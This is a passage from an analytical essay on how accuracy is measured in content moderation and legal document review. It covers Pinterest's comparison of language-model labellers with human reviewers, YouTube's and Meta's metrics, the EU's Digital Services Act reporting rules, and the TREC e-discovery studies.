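| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few false positives | −19.0 | +19.5 | +43.5 | −1.0 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 | −25.3 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −10.9 | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 | −11.0 |

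The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that a reviewer or model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and informedness is recall minus the false positive rate.

Changing the prompt moved GPT-5's recall by almost 24 points. Pinterest can make a change like that in seconds, while retraining a global workforce is slow and expensive. The change affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much less, and it wrongly flagged far more items than the human reviewer with both versions of the prompt.

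Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are on par with a single non-expert but short of the specialists. That is reasonable by F1, but F1 doesn't count innocent items that were correctly passed, so Gemini 2.5 Pro with the balanced prompt is only half a point behind the human reviewer on F1 and 25 points behind on informedness.

The paper reports differences between scores but not the absolute scores. Because all these measures come from the same four counts, the absolute scores can be estimated from the differences. A reviewer with a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 14%, on a set with about 57% positives, would reproduce the published differences to within about one point. These are estimates, not Pinterest's figures. On the same estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the balanced prompt flagged about 62% of the negative items.

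The estimates also suggest that the human reviewers shared many of their errors. If three such reviewers erred independently, their majority vote would have a recall of about 84% and a false positive rate of about 5%. The actual majority vote had a recall of about 79% and a false positive rate of about 11%. Pinterest used majority votes of this kind for its prevalence labels before it switched to a language model.

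Newer models have since superseded all of these. A companion paper from Pinterest, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), reports results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which have also been superseded. In two unnamed policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4.0 and 8.2 points higher than a single reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 3.3 and 3.7 points higher. A majority vote of three language-model answers had recall 5.0 points lower than the reviewer's in the first area and a false positive rate 2.7 points lower, and it nearly matched the reviewer in the second. The prompts and golden sets may also have changed between the two papers, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

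### Why precision does not carry over to live content

This formula gives a model's precision at any prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Take a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent items:

| Share of items that are violations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
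| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Every row shows the same model. It looks excellent on a balanced set, but when 1% of items are violations, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on prevalence in this way, so they are safer to carry over from a golden set. But they may still change with the mix of items. Pinterest fills its set with edge cases, while most innocent images on the platform are probably easy to recognise. A model that wrongly flags 10% of the innocent items in the golden set could have a much lower rate on live content, but the benchmark can't show how much lower.

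When violations are rare, false positives also distort prevalence estimates more than misses do. The measured prevalence is recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence). If the true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure, and about half of the items counted as violations are not violations. A model that misses half of all violations can understate prevalence by no more than half.

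Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to limit false positives and plans its checks around the number of innocent items it needs. Even if a model wrongly flags none of 3,000 innocent images, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. As the example shows, that is enough to nearly double the measured prevalence of a rare violation.

For the same reason, similar overall scores are weak evidence that a model can replace people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that a language model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers on accuracy and 0.5% on F1, and concludes that the automated system performs on par with human review. Those figures match GPT-4.1's results in the adult-content benchmark, where the model's false positive rate was 20 points higher than the human reviewer's.

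### Replacing people in the prevalence measurement

Tian and colleagues report that replacing three-person majority votes with a language model made prevalence labels over 30 times cheaper and cut the waiting time to a tenth. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports a cost saving of about 95%, or 20 times, and says the system can label more than a million items a day. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes how Pinterest's search team also automated its human labelling, using fine-tuned language models to judge whether search results are relevant. The team first compared the models' judgements with human ones.

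To measure prevalence, Pinterest draws a new sample every day. An item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from an existing classifier. If two images have the same number of views and risk scores of 0.8 and 0.01, the first is about 80 times as likely to be sampled, but it counts for one-eightieth as much in the estimate each time it is. This weighting removes the bias from favouring high-risk items. Using risk scores as well as views also finds more violations for the same labelling budget. In a year of production data, it raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone.

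If the classifier goes out of date, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In a simulation, a badly degraded classifier widened the confidence interval by 63%. Relying too heavily on the risk score also makes the estimate less precise, because a few low-scoring items then get very large weights. The most extreme setting in the simulation made the interval almost three times as wide as the standard setting did.

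The language model that labels the sample is separate from the models that remove content. The removal models' scores only help select items for the sample. This separation reduces the risk that both kinds of model will miss the same violations, but doesn't rule it out.

Before Pinterest launches a prevalence metric, the model and its prompt must meet a minimum standard on the golden set. Pinterest also compares the model's labels with the majority label from three people, and launches the metric only if the differences are within limits set for that policy. After launch, it monitors the model in two ways.

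To check for content drift, Pinterest tests the model on the items added in each new version of the golden set. If the model's score drops sharply, Pinterest investigates and may write a new prompt. But the score could also drop because the new items are harder, since Pinterest chooses them for being unlike the old ones. Scoring human reviewers on the same items would help, because a drop in only the model's score would be stronger evidence of a problem with the model.

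To check system stability, Pinterest reruns the same model and prompt on the version of the golden set it used for the original baseline. The items and instructions are the same, so a significant change in the score suggests a software bug, a change in another component or randomness in the model's output.

The companion paper also describes a check on live content, in which people label a random part of the daily sample. These labels are the best source for the error rates that affect the prevalence figure, because the items come from the same sampling design and Pinterest can weight them in the same way. The weighting matters because a model that makes most of its mistakes on heavily viewed images would distort prevalence more than you would expect from its average error rate.

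Specialists also examine popular images that the model flags on several consecutive days. They decide whether each one reveals an ambiguous policy, a new kind of abuse or a mistake by the model. This review should be good at catching false positives, but it misses popular violations that the model doesn't flag.

More data would do little to improve some of these metrics. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence. According to the companion paper, short-term movements in many areas come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and changes in what people view.

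Pinterest keeps the model's absolute error rates confidential. In an EU transparency report, Pinterest (2024) instead published a "possible error rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was below 1% for individual posts that it took down automatically as adult content. It was 47% for accounts that it deactivated over child safety, because the company prefers to deactivate first and deal with appeals afterwards. Like the success rate of appeals, the reversal rate is a poor measure of accuracy.

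### When the policy changes

When Pinterest changes a policy, the specialists relabel the existing golden set under the new rules. The policy team can then compare the old and new labels to see how many items have moved from allowed to forbidden, or the other way, before anyone retrains a reviewer or rewrites a prompt. Pinterest then scores its reviewers and models against the new labels only. Facebook's moderators in Phoenix lost points when they followed an outdated post. Testing them on relabelled items before a new rule took effect could have shown who had not yet learned it.

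The comparison would be more informative if the specialists also relabelled some items under the old policy. For example, if they change 10% of labels under the new policy but would change 4% on a second pass under the old one, a large part of the apparent effect could be inconsistency.

Language models also make it cheaper to relabel earlier samples, which Pinterest does periodically under the current policy so that its figures remain comparable over time. If three people labelled every item, Pinterest would have to pay for that labelling again each time.

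### Who checks the specialists

Tian and colleagues treat the golden set's labels as correct. They do not report how often two specialists give the same item the same label, or how many items the set contains. They take low agreement between reviewers as a sign of an ambiguous policy, so measuring agreement between specialists would show how much ambiguity remains in the golden set.

The size of the set also affects how precise the scores are. If it had 500 positive items, the 95% margin of error on a recall of 75% would be nearly four points, about as large as the advantage of the three-person majority. Comparing everyone on the same items makes the differences somewhat more precise than that, but without knowing the size, it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

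Random mistakes by the specialists would probably not change the rankings much. If 5% of golden labels were wrong at random, differences in accuracy would shrink by a tenth and the order would stay the same. Errors that the specialists share with the reviewers are more serious. Suppose the specialists misread the policy on 4% of items, the reviewers learned the same misreading in training, and a model working from the written policy labels those items correctly. Those items should put the model four points ahead in accuracy, but the benchmark puts the reviewers four points ahead instead. That eight-point swing is larger than the accuracy gap between the single reviewer and any of GPT-5, GPT-4.1 or the three-person majority.

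Engineers also tune prompts to match the golden set, so they may teach the model the specialists' mistakes, which can then spread to other measurements. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest tracks the prevalence of several kinds of content in about 100 product experiments a day. Using the language model for every experiment would cost too much, so Pinterest groups items by their score from a cheaper classifier and estimates the prevalence in each group from the language model's existing labels. In about 300 audits, the cheaper method's 95% confidence interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time. Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as ground truth and acknowledge that any errors in those labels affect both methods. The audits therefore test whether the cheaper method reproduces the language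 model's results, and would not detect the problem if both had inherited a wrong version of a policy.

For one of the two policy areas in the companion paper, Pinterest's specialists reviewed the golden set again before the test, though the paper does not say how many labels they changed. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, two trained experts who had not helped settle the final labels independently labelled a subset, and the paper reports how often they agreed with the benchmark. At Pinterest, the policy experts would be the obvious people to do this, because they rank above the specialists. If they relabelled 400 random items from the golden set without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 5% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about two percentage points.

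## Outside checks on YouTube and Meta, and what EU law asks for

The people who check labels at Pinterest and Facebook work for those companies or their contractors. Outsiders brought in by YouTube and Meta approved how the companies calculate their published figures, but did not relabel any content. EU law now requires large platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but largely lets each platform decide what counts as an error.

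### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube's main measure of its moderation is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that YouTube counts views because a video that reaches thousands of people within hours can do more harm than one that stays up for a day and gets 100 views. To estimate the rate, YouTube takes a sample of views and has reviewers decide whether each video breaks the rules. The rate was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years before.

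Google, which owns YouTube, paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube uses a classifier's scores to divide views into four bands of risk, with a fifth band for views of videos that have no score. YouTube samples the riskier bands more heavily, then weights each band by its share of all views. It resets the sample sizes daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. With about 4,000 sampled views a day, the estimated violative view rate for early 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound".

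That margin covers only sampling error. Barnett did not evaluate the quality of the human ratings and had no access to YouTube's underlying data or code, according to a footnote. Barnett still thought reviewers' errors were unlikely to be common, because YouTube lets reviewers consult senior colleagues and language experts, gives them feedback from tests and audits, and allows 14 days after each quarter for corrections.

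As at Pinterest, even very uncommon labelling errors matter when violations are this rare. Suppose reviewers catch every violation but wrongly flag 0.05% of acceptable views. A published rate of 0.18% would then mean a true rate of 0.13%. If they instead make no false flags but miss a fifth of violations, the true rate would be 0.225%. In both cases reviewers label about 99.95% of views correctly, but the published rate is off by four or five times its margin of error.

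Because of the weighting, some mistakes distort the estimate more than others. In an illustration that Barnett based on YouTube's approach, the lowest-risk band contains 80% of views and gets about half of the day's 4,000 samples. One wrong flag in that band adds 0.04 percentage points to the day's estimate, a fifth of the true rate of 0.2%. YouTube could have a second person check every flag there with little extra work, since the day's sample from that band should contain fewer than four real violations. Finding missed violations would take far more work, because someone would have to recheck the roughly 2,000 views that reviewers had passed.

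The published rate includes views that reviewers wrongly flagged, so, sampling error aside, wrong flags cannot exceed 0.18% of views. Missed violations lower the rate, so it doesn't limit how many there could be.

Rule changes can also affect the rate. It rose from 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase.

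### How YouTube checks its reviewers

Google said in 2022 that YouTube tests new guidelines on moderators before enforcing them. The most experienced moderators try them first. If they reach a very high level of accuracy, hundreds of others with different backgrounds, languages and levels of experience try the guidelines too. YouTube then revises the wording until the larger group does about as well, which can take a few months. After the launch, quality assurance leads meet every week to discuss difficult decisions.

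These trials test the rule as well as the raters, so YouTube can fix ambiguous wording before it causes many errors. But Google does not define "very high" or say who decides the correct answers. If the people who wrote the guidelines decide, the trials measure how well moderators can reproduce the writers' interpretation of the guidelines.

YouTube has also said that it collects several opinions per video on borderline content and uses certified experts in some critical areas. Experts are more useful than extra opinions where most people would make the same mistake, such as believing a false medical claim that sounds plausible.

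*Measuring Human Label Consistency by Cross-batch Ratings Comparisons* (Wang and Rubin, 2024), published by Google, describes a technique for measuring how consistent raters are. Raters label a batch of videos. The organisation then resamples the batch, gives the videos new identifiers, shuffles them and sends them out as a second batch. A private list links the new identifiers to the old ones, so analysts can compare the two sets of ratings.

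This list matters because totals can hide inconsistency. Suppose raters flag 18 of 10,000 videos in each batch, but only 12 of the flagged videos are the same. The violation rate is 0.18% in both batches, even though a third of the flags in each do not appear in the other.

The second batch can go to the same raters or to different ones. The disguise makes raters less likely to repeat an answer from memory or take extra care because they have spotted a test. It probably works better for ordinary videos than for memorable ones, since a new identifier does not change what the rater sees.

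### Meta's advisory group and its accountants

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018 to judge whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University led the group, whose members were experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance. The members were not Facebook employees but were paid, according to Princeton SPIA (2019).

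The group could question Facebook's engineers and saw confidential descriptions of how the company sampled and labelled content. It had no access to user data, and Facebook says the group was not set up to audit the labelling. The group therefore relied on Facebook's description when it approved the design of the company's internal accuracy audit.

In 2019 the group reported that the metrics were reasonable and compared prevalence to the way governments measure crime. It also made 15 recommendations, which included:

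- publishing accuracy rates
- publishing, separately from accuracy, how often users appeal and how often Facebook reverses its decisions
- comparing reviewers' judgements with users' interpretations of the rules, as well as with the official interpretation
- releasing anonymised or aggregated versions of the data behind the metrics

Facebook replied that accuracy was hard to define because reasonable people disagree about whether some content breaks the rules. Such disagreement does limit the score a reviewer can get. If a tenth of posts are so ambiguous that the reviewer and the auditor might as well each toss a coin, they will disagree on 5% of all posts even if they make no mistakes on the rest, and the best possible score will be 95%.

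But Facebook was already calculating an accuracy score for its contractors. It could have published that score along with how often its auditors disagreed with each other, which would have given readers some idea of how much of the apparent error was due to ambiguity. Meta only began publishing the precision of its enforcement in December 2025.

Facebook also rejected comparing reviewers' judgements with users' judgements, saying that many users do not know or understand the rules and that it can act on very few of their reports. That is a good reason not to mark a reviewer wrong for disagreeing with users. But the comparison could still have shown where the rules differ from what people expect, and Facebook said it would look for ways to study how users interpret the rules.

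The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) later examined Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. In an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had designed suitable controls and calculated its metrics according to its stated criteria. The controls covered how Meta collected data, moved it between systems, added it up, explained changes and restricted access. For example, Meta calculated each metric at least twice and investigated any difference of more than 0.1%.

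EY expressly gave no opinion on how Meta identified or labelled violating content, or on an appendix in which Meta says that at least two people reviewed every item in its prevalence samples, with a third to break ties. Meta makes no such commitment for its newer precision figure.

The second reviewer matters much more to these figures than the second calculation. Facebook reported that violating nudity or sexual activity made up 0.03% of views in that quarter. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable views, using one reviewer per item would have produced a figure of at least 0.5%. Two reviewers and a tiebreaker who erred independently would wrongly flag only about 0.0075% of views, but that is still a quarter of the published figure. If Meta's 0.1% limit is relative to the metric, this error is also about 250 times the discrepancy that would have led Meta to investigate its arithmetic.

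EY could have tested part of this without judging any content itself, by sampling items and checking whether two people had labelled each one, whether they had worked separately, and how often they had disagreed.

### The EU's duty to report accuracy

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 15 requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official EU language.

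The duty does not cover human moderators. The largest platforms must report how many moderators they have for each language and the moderators' qualifications and training, but not how often the moderators are wrong. Yet a platform usually needs human labels to measure the accuracy of its automated systems.

When violations are rare, an automated system, like a human rater, can score well on plain accuracy while missing most of them. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) demonstrated this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic.

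Wei and colleagues propose that regulators read "accuracy" as precision and recall, and they connect each measure to a right that the EU protects. Every wrongly removed post interferes with someone's freedom of expression, so precision reflects how well a platform respects that freedom. Missing a post may leave discriminatory content online, so recall reflects the right to non-discrimination. Platforms can trade one for the other by changing how confident a system must be before it removes a post, and a single summary figure would not show that choice.

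Estimating recall takes more labels than estimating precision, because recall also depends on the violations that remain visible. If one visible post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample needs about 96,000 labels to estimate that share to within 20%. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which YouTube already uses for its view rate. In a trial on six Reddit forums, it reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack, so they could only estimate that moderators had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in a politics forum and 84% in a legal advice forum.

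The law also does not specify which labels count as correct. Labellers could apply national laws or the platform's own terms, and they could judge all visible content or only posts that users reported. Wei and colleagues point out that the platform's terms are easier to apply, because platforms have already turned them into instructions for reviewers. But the platform would then write the rules, train the labellers and grade its own system. A system that left up a post that was illegal in Germany but allowed by the platform's terms would be marked correct.

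### What platforms have counted as errors

Google's services used several different definitions of error in the company's last report before common EU templates took effect, Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025:

| Service | Published figure | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 88% accuracy | An automated decision that human evaluators disagree with, in a random sample |
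| Google's ads | 0.17% overturned | An automated decision that a later human review reverses |
| Google Play apps | Under 1% reversed | An automated action that a developer successfully appeals |
| YouTube | 0.14–0.15% violative view rate | A view of a violating video; wrongly removed videos do not count |

Of these, the Maps figure comes closest to measuring accuracy, because it includes decisions that nobody complained about. Reversal figures leave out wrong decisions that nobody challenges or reviews again. Google Shopping reported that less than 0.05% of its automated actions were overturned, but that 71% of closed appeals succeeded. Neither figure is an error rate, because so few sellers appealed.

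Google Maps also gave its accuracy by language, treating the human evaluation as ground truth. The scores ranged from 72% for Maltese and 76% for Irish to 94% for Greek and Norwegian. The confidence intervals suggest that people checked roughly 130 items per language. That sample is large enough to show a difference between Maltese and Greek, but not between French (88%) and Latvian (84%).

Google listed no Maps moderators for Maltese or Irish, and said that its reviewers sometimes use translation tools. If the evaluators also relied on translations, some of the apparent errors could have been made by the evaluators and not the system. The evidence for this is weak, however, because Google also listed none for Bulgarian, which scored 88%.

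Platforms have had to use common templates for data from 1 July 2025 onwards, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first round of reports from eight social media platforms. Three of them gave these overall figures for the second half of 2025, with YouTube's advertising left out:

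| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |

The last column is an estimate from the other three, not a figure that the platforms published. It assumes that each platform's three measures describe the same set of items, in which case:

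share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

Facebook's systems missed 48% of violations, yet their accuracy rounds to 100%. This is possible only because violations were very rare among the items Facebook tested. By the same reasoning, nearly everything in TikTok's test was a violation, as might happen if it tested mainly content its systems had already flagged. A system that flagged every item in such a test would have an accuracy and a precision of about 96% and a recall of 100%. TikTok's lower accuracy and higher recall therefore don't show whether its systems are better or worse than Facebook's.

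The assumption behind the estimate may not hold for every platform. Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, 94% precision and 95% recall, but no single set of items could produce all three. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems, and TikTok may have done the same.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is the strangest figure. Taken literally, it means that YouTube's systems missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, while Google says that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content. The figure is about the same as YouTube's violative view rate earlier that year. YouTube may have entered that rate in the recall column, although a lower view rate is better, unlike a lower recall.

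The breakdown by language was also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it could hide poor performance in one of those languages.

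The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the templates make it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. Comparing accuracy would require more information. Wei and colleagues note that the four counts in a confusion matrix are enough to calculate accuracy, precision, recall and any similar measure. If platforms published those counts, they would also need to explain how they chose the items, whose labels they treated as correct, and how often a second person, working independently, gave the same label.

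## Legal document review: the precision and recall of lawyers

EU law largely lets platforms choose whose labels count as correct, but in an American lawsuit a senior lawyer must take responsibility for that choice. During discovery, a stage before trial, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that the other side's requests cover. After a reasonable inquiry, an attorney must certify that the response is complete and accurate.

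A large case can involve millions of emails, too many for one attorney to read. Traditionally, teams of less senior lawyers label every document. In technology-assisted review, people label a small part of the collection and software uses their labels to find the rest. Recall usually matters more than precision. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot explain in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010) that when a party fails to produce documents, a court can tell the jury that it may hold the failure against that party. The penalties for handing over too much are usually milder.

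Reviewers are poor judges of their own recall. In a 1985 study that Roitblat and colleagues cite, legal teams searched about 40,000 documents about a train accident and thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. This was partly because the documents referred to the accident in many different ways, such as "the unfortunate incident".

### How the TREC Legal Track worked

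The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of US government-sponsored tests of search technology. In 2008, TREC redesigned the interactive task in its Legal Track so that a single attorney, the Topic Authority, decided what each request meant. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe the next year's test, which used about 570,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron and seven mock requests:

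1. The Topic Authority defines what is responsive. Each competing team can consult this person for up to ten hours.
2. Each team submits a list of every document it considers responsive.
3. The organisers divide the collection into strata according to which teams submitted each document. Five teams produce 32 strata, from documents that all five submitted to documents that none did. The organisers sample every stratum, taking proportionally more from some small ones.
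4. Assessors, who are law students or professional reviewers, label the sample using written guidelines.
5. The teams see these labels and appeal any they think are wrong.
6. The Topic Authority rules on each appeal. The organisers then weight the final labels by stratum to estimate every team's recall and precision.

The lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack analysed the appeals in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012). They report that assessors labelled 49,285 documents in 2009 and that teams appealed 2,976 of the labels, or 6%. The Topic Authorities reversed 89% of the appealed labels, overturning 29% of all "responsive" labels but only 2.6% of "non-responsive" ones.

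### What appeals leave uncorrected

The Topic Authority sees only the labels that somebody disputes. If an assessor wrongly marks as responsive a document that no team submitted, every team's recall falls, so the teams have a reason to appeal. If an assessor overlooks a responsive document that every team also missed, the teams' recall rises and nobody appeals. Facebook's moderators in Phoenix had a similar incentive to appeal only the decisions that hurt their scores.

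Suppose 1,000 documents are responsive, one team finds 800 of them, and every team misses the other 200. If the assessors recognise only 60% of those 200, the reference labels contain 920 responsive documents. That team's recall then appears to be 87%, although it is really 80%.

The quality of the reference labels also depends on how hard the teams work on their appeals. On one request, about contacts with financial analysts, the Topic Authority reversed none of the 6,860 non-responsive labels. On the other six requests, the share of non-responsive labels reversed ranged from 1.2% to 8.6%. The assessors may have been unusually good on the financial analyst request, or the teams may have appealed less.

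A Topic Authority who rules on an appeal also knows that somebody thinks the label is wrong, which could influence the decision. TREC could have reduced both problems by mixing a random sample of unappealed labels into the appeals, without telling the Topic Authority which were which.

### Reviewing a finished case again

Roitblat and colleagues had access to a real review of documents, which the Justice Department had requested when the telecoms company Verizon bought its rival MCI. Over about four months, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million, and Verizon handed over 176,440 of them.

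About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each labelled the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original labels. Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of documents and Team B on 72%. The two teams agreed with each other on 70%, with a kappa of only 0.24. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and co-author of the study, then settled the teams' 1,487 disagreements, also without seeing the original labels.

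Two commercial classification systems also labelled the wider collection. The results look very different depending on which labels count as correct:

| | Recall, original review as reference | Precision, original review as reference | Recall, adjudicated labels as reference | Precision, adjudicated labels as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 49% | 20% | 77% | 61% |
| Team B | 54% | 18% | 84% | 56% |
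| System C | 46% | 27% | – | – |
| System D | 53% | 29% | – | – |
| Original attorneys | – | – | 23% | 44% |

According to the study's published counts, the original attorneys had marked only 216 of the 955 documents that were responsive after adjudication, in a review that cost $13.6 million. This apparently poor result depends on reference labels that the litigator had only partly checked. Wherever Teams A and B agreed, their shared answer became the reference label without the litigator's review.

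In the published counts, the two teams agreed with each other but not with the original attorneys on 567 documents, none of which the litigator saw. Both teams marked 428 of these responsive and 139 not responsive. The attorneys' recall was 23% if the teams were right about all 567, and 53% if the attorneys were. Even at 53%, the attorneys missed almost half of the responsive documents, assuming that the litigator's decisions were correct and that the meaning of "responsive" had not changed in the intervening two years.

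Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the systems were at least as accurate as a human team, but warned that they had no solid ground truth. One of the systems had learned partly from the adjudicated labels, so the researchers could compare the systems fairly only with the original review. Changing the reference labels moves the human teams' scores by much more than the systems' advantage in that comparison. The systems may also have benefited because software tends to treat similar documents alike, while people's judgments vary randomly.

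### Manual review against technology-assisted review

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used the TREC data from 2009 to make a more direct comparison. They scored the assessors' first labels against the final labels, in the same way that TREC scored the teams. They then compared the results with those of two teams, one from the University of Waterloo and one from the legal search company H5:

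| Request | Assessors' recall | Team's recall | Assessors' precision | Team's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Average | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

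The teams' advantage in average precision was highly significant, but their advantage in average recall was not. The teams had much higher recall on two requests, and the differences on the other three were not significant.

The assessors' 5% precision on prepay transactions is compatible with judging most documents correctly, because responsive documents were so rare. The Waterloo team's results imply that there were about 2,500 among the collection's 836,165 documents. At a recall of 76%, wrongly flagging only about 4% of the irrelevant documents would reduce precision to 5%.

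The study mainly compares two ways of using people, rather than people with machines. Waterloo's reviewers spent about 118 hours on four requests. They searched for likely documents, labelled them and trained a classifier, which then chose more documents for them to label. A person looked at every document the team submitted, but the team reviewed only 0.5% to 4.1% of the collection for each request, and those documents were much more likely than average to be responsive.

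Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they expected those two to show the benefits of the technology, so the results don't show how well technology-assisted review performs in general. Neither was neutral, since Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry and Grossman was the Topic Authority for the request that H5 handled. The software is now very old, but there is less reason to think people have become much better at reviewing thousands of emails.

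### Errors or differences of opinion

Low agreement between reviews led some lawyers to argue that responsiveness is a matter of opinion, which would make it pointless to measure a reviewer's recall. Barnett and Godjevac, for example, compared seven reviews and found that pairs of them agreed on 66% to 85% of documents.

Grossman and Cormack answered with a game in which they asked eleven specialists, mostly lawyers and judges, which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Agreement between pairs of players ranged from 12% to 100%, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. People can therefore disagree widely even when a question has a definite answer. The game does not show that whether a document is responsive has a definite answer, so they also examined the disputed documents.

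They took up to 50 reversed labels of each type for each request and judged whether reasonable people could disagree about them. They found that the Topic Authority was clearly right on almost 90% and clearly wrong on about 5%. Only about 5% were arguable, though they had expected most to be.

However, many of these answers were clear only because the Topic Authority had already made a decision. In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack had sorted 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers missed on two of the requests. They considered 65% plain errors, such as overlooking an email in which someone wrote "I'll be shredding". Another 31% were responsive only under the Topic Authority's interpretation. For example, automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full counted as documents about destroying evidence because they told users to delete messages. A different senior lawyer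 might reasonably have excluded them.

Topic Authorities from the 2008 test, quoted by Roitblat and colleagues, also said that lawyers judge relevance differently depending on the opponent, the risk of disclosure and how much they know about the case. A reviewer who misses a document that counts as relevant in a given case has still made an error, so it makes sense to measure recall within a case. But a reviewer's recall in one case can be a poor guide to their recall in the next.

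Topic Authorities can also change their minds. Cormack disagreed with, or was unsure about, ten of Grossman's decisions as Topic Authority. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier labels, confirming five decisions, reversing three and finding two documents arguable. All three reversals restored the label of the assessor whom Grossman had originally overruled. These documents were unusually difficult, so the overall rate of reversals would be much lower.

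The argument over human review resumed in 2020, when Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argued in *Humans Against the Machines* that attorney review significantly improves the set of documents a party hands over. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the article contained a material error, which Keeling and colleagues denied. Grossman and Cormack also pointed to earlier evidence that when people screen a classifier's selections, precision rises but recall falls. The fall in recall is to be expected, because people who see only the selected documents can reject some but cannot add any. If a classifier finds 80% of the responsive documents and the reviewers correctly keep 80% of those, the final recall is 64%. Whether the screening is an improvement depends on how serious it is to miss a document.

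### Estimating recall from two samples

Outside a research project, an organisation has to estimate recall from a limited number of extra labels. The rater in the opening example flagged 258 of 10,000 items and passed 9,742. Suppose a checker re-rates 100 of the flagged items and confirms 62, then re-rates 400 of the passed items and finds two that the rater missed. The estimate is:

- correct flags: 62/100 × 258 ≈ 160
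- misses: 2/400 × 9,742 ≈ 49
- recall: 160 / (160 + 49) ≈ 77%

This is close to the true figure of 80%, but partly by luck. Two misses in a sample of 400 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 6 to 175 misses among all the passed items. Recall could therefore be between about 48% and 96%, even if the number of correct flags were known exactly. The sample of 100 flagged items, by contrast, measures precision to within about ten percentage points.

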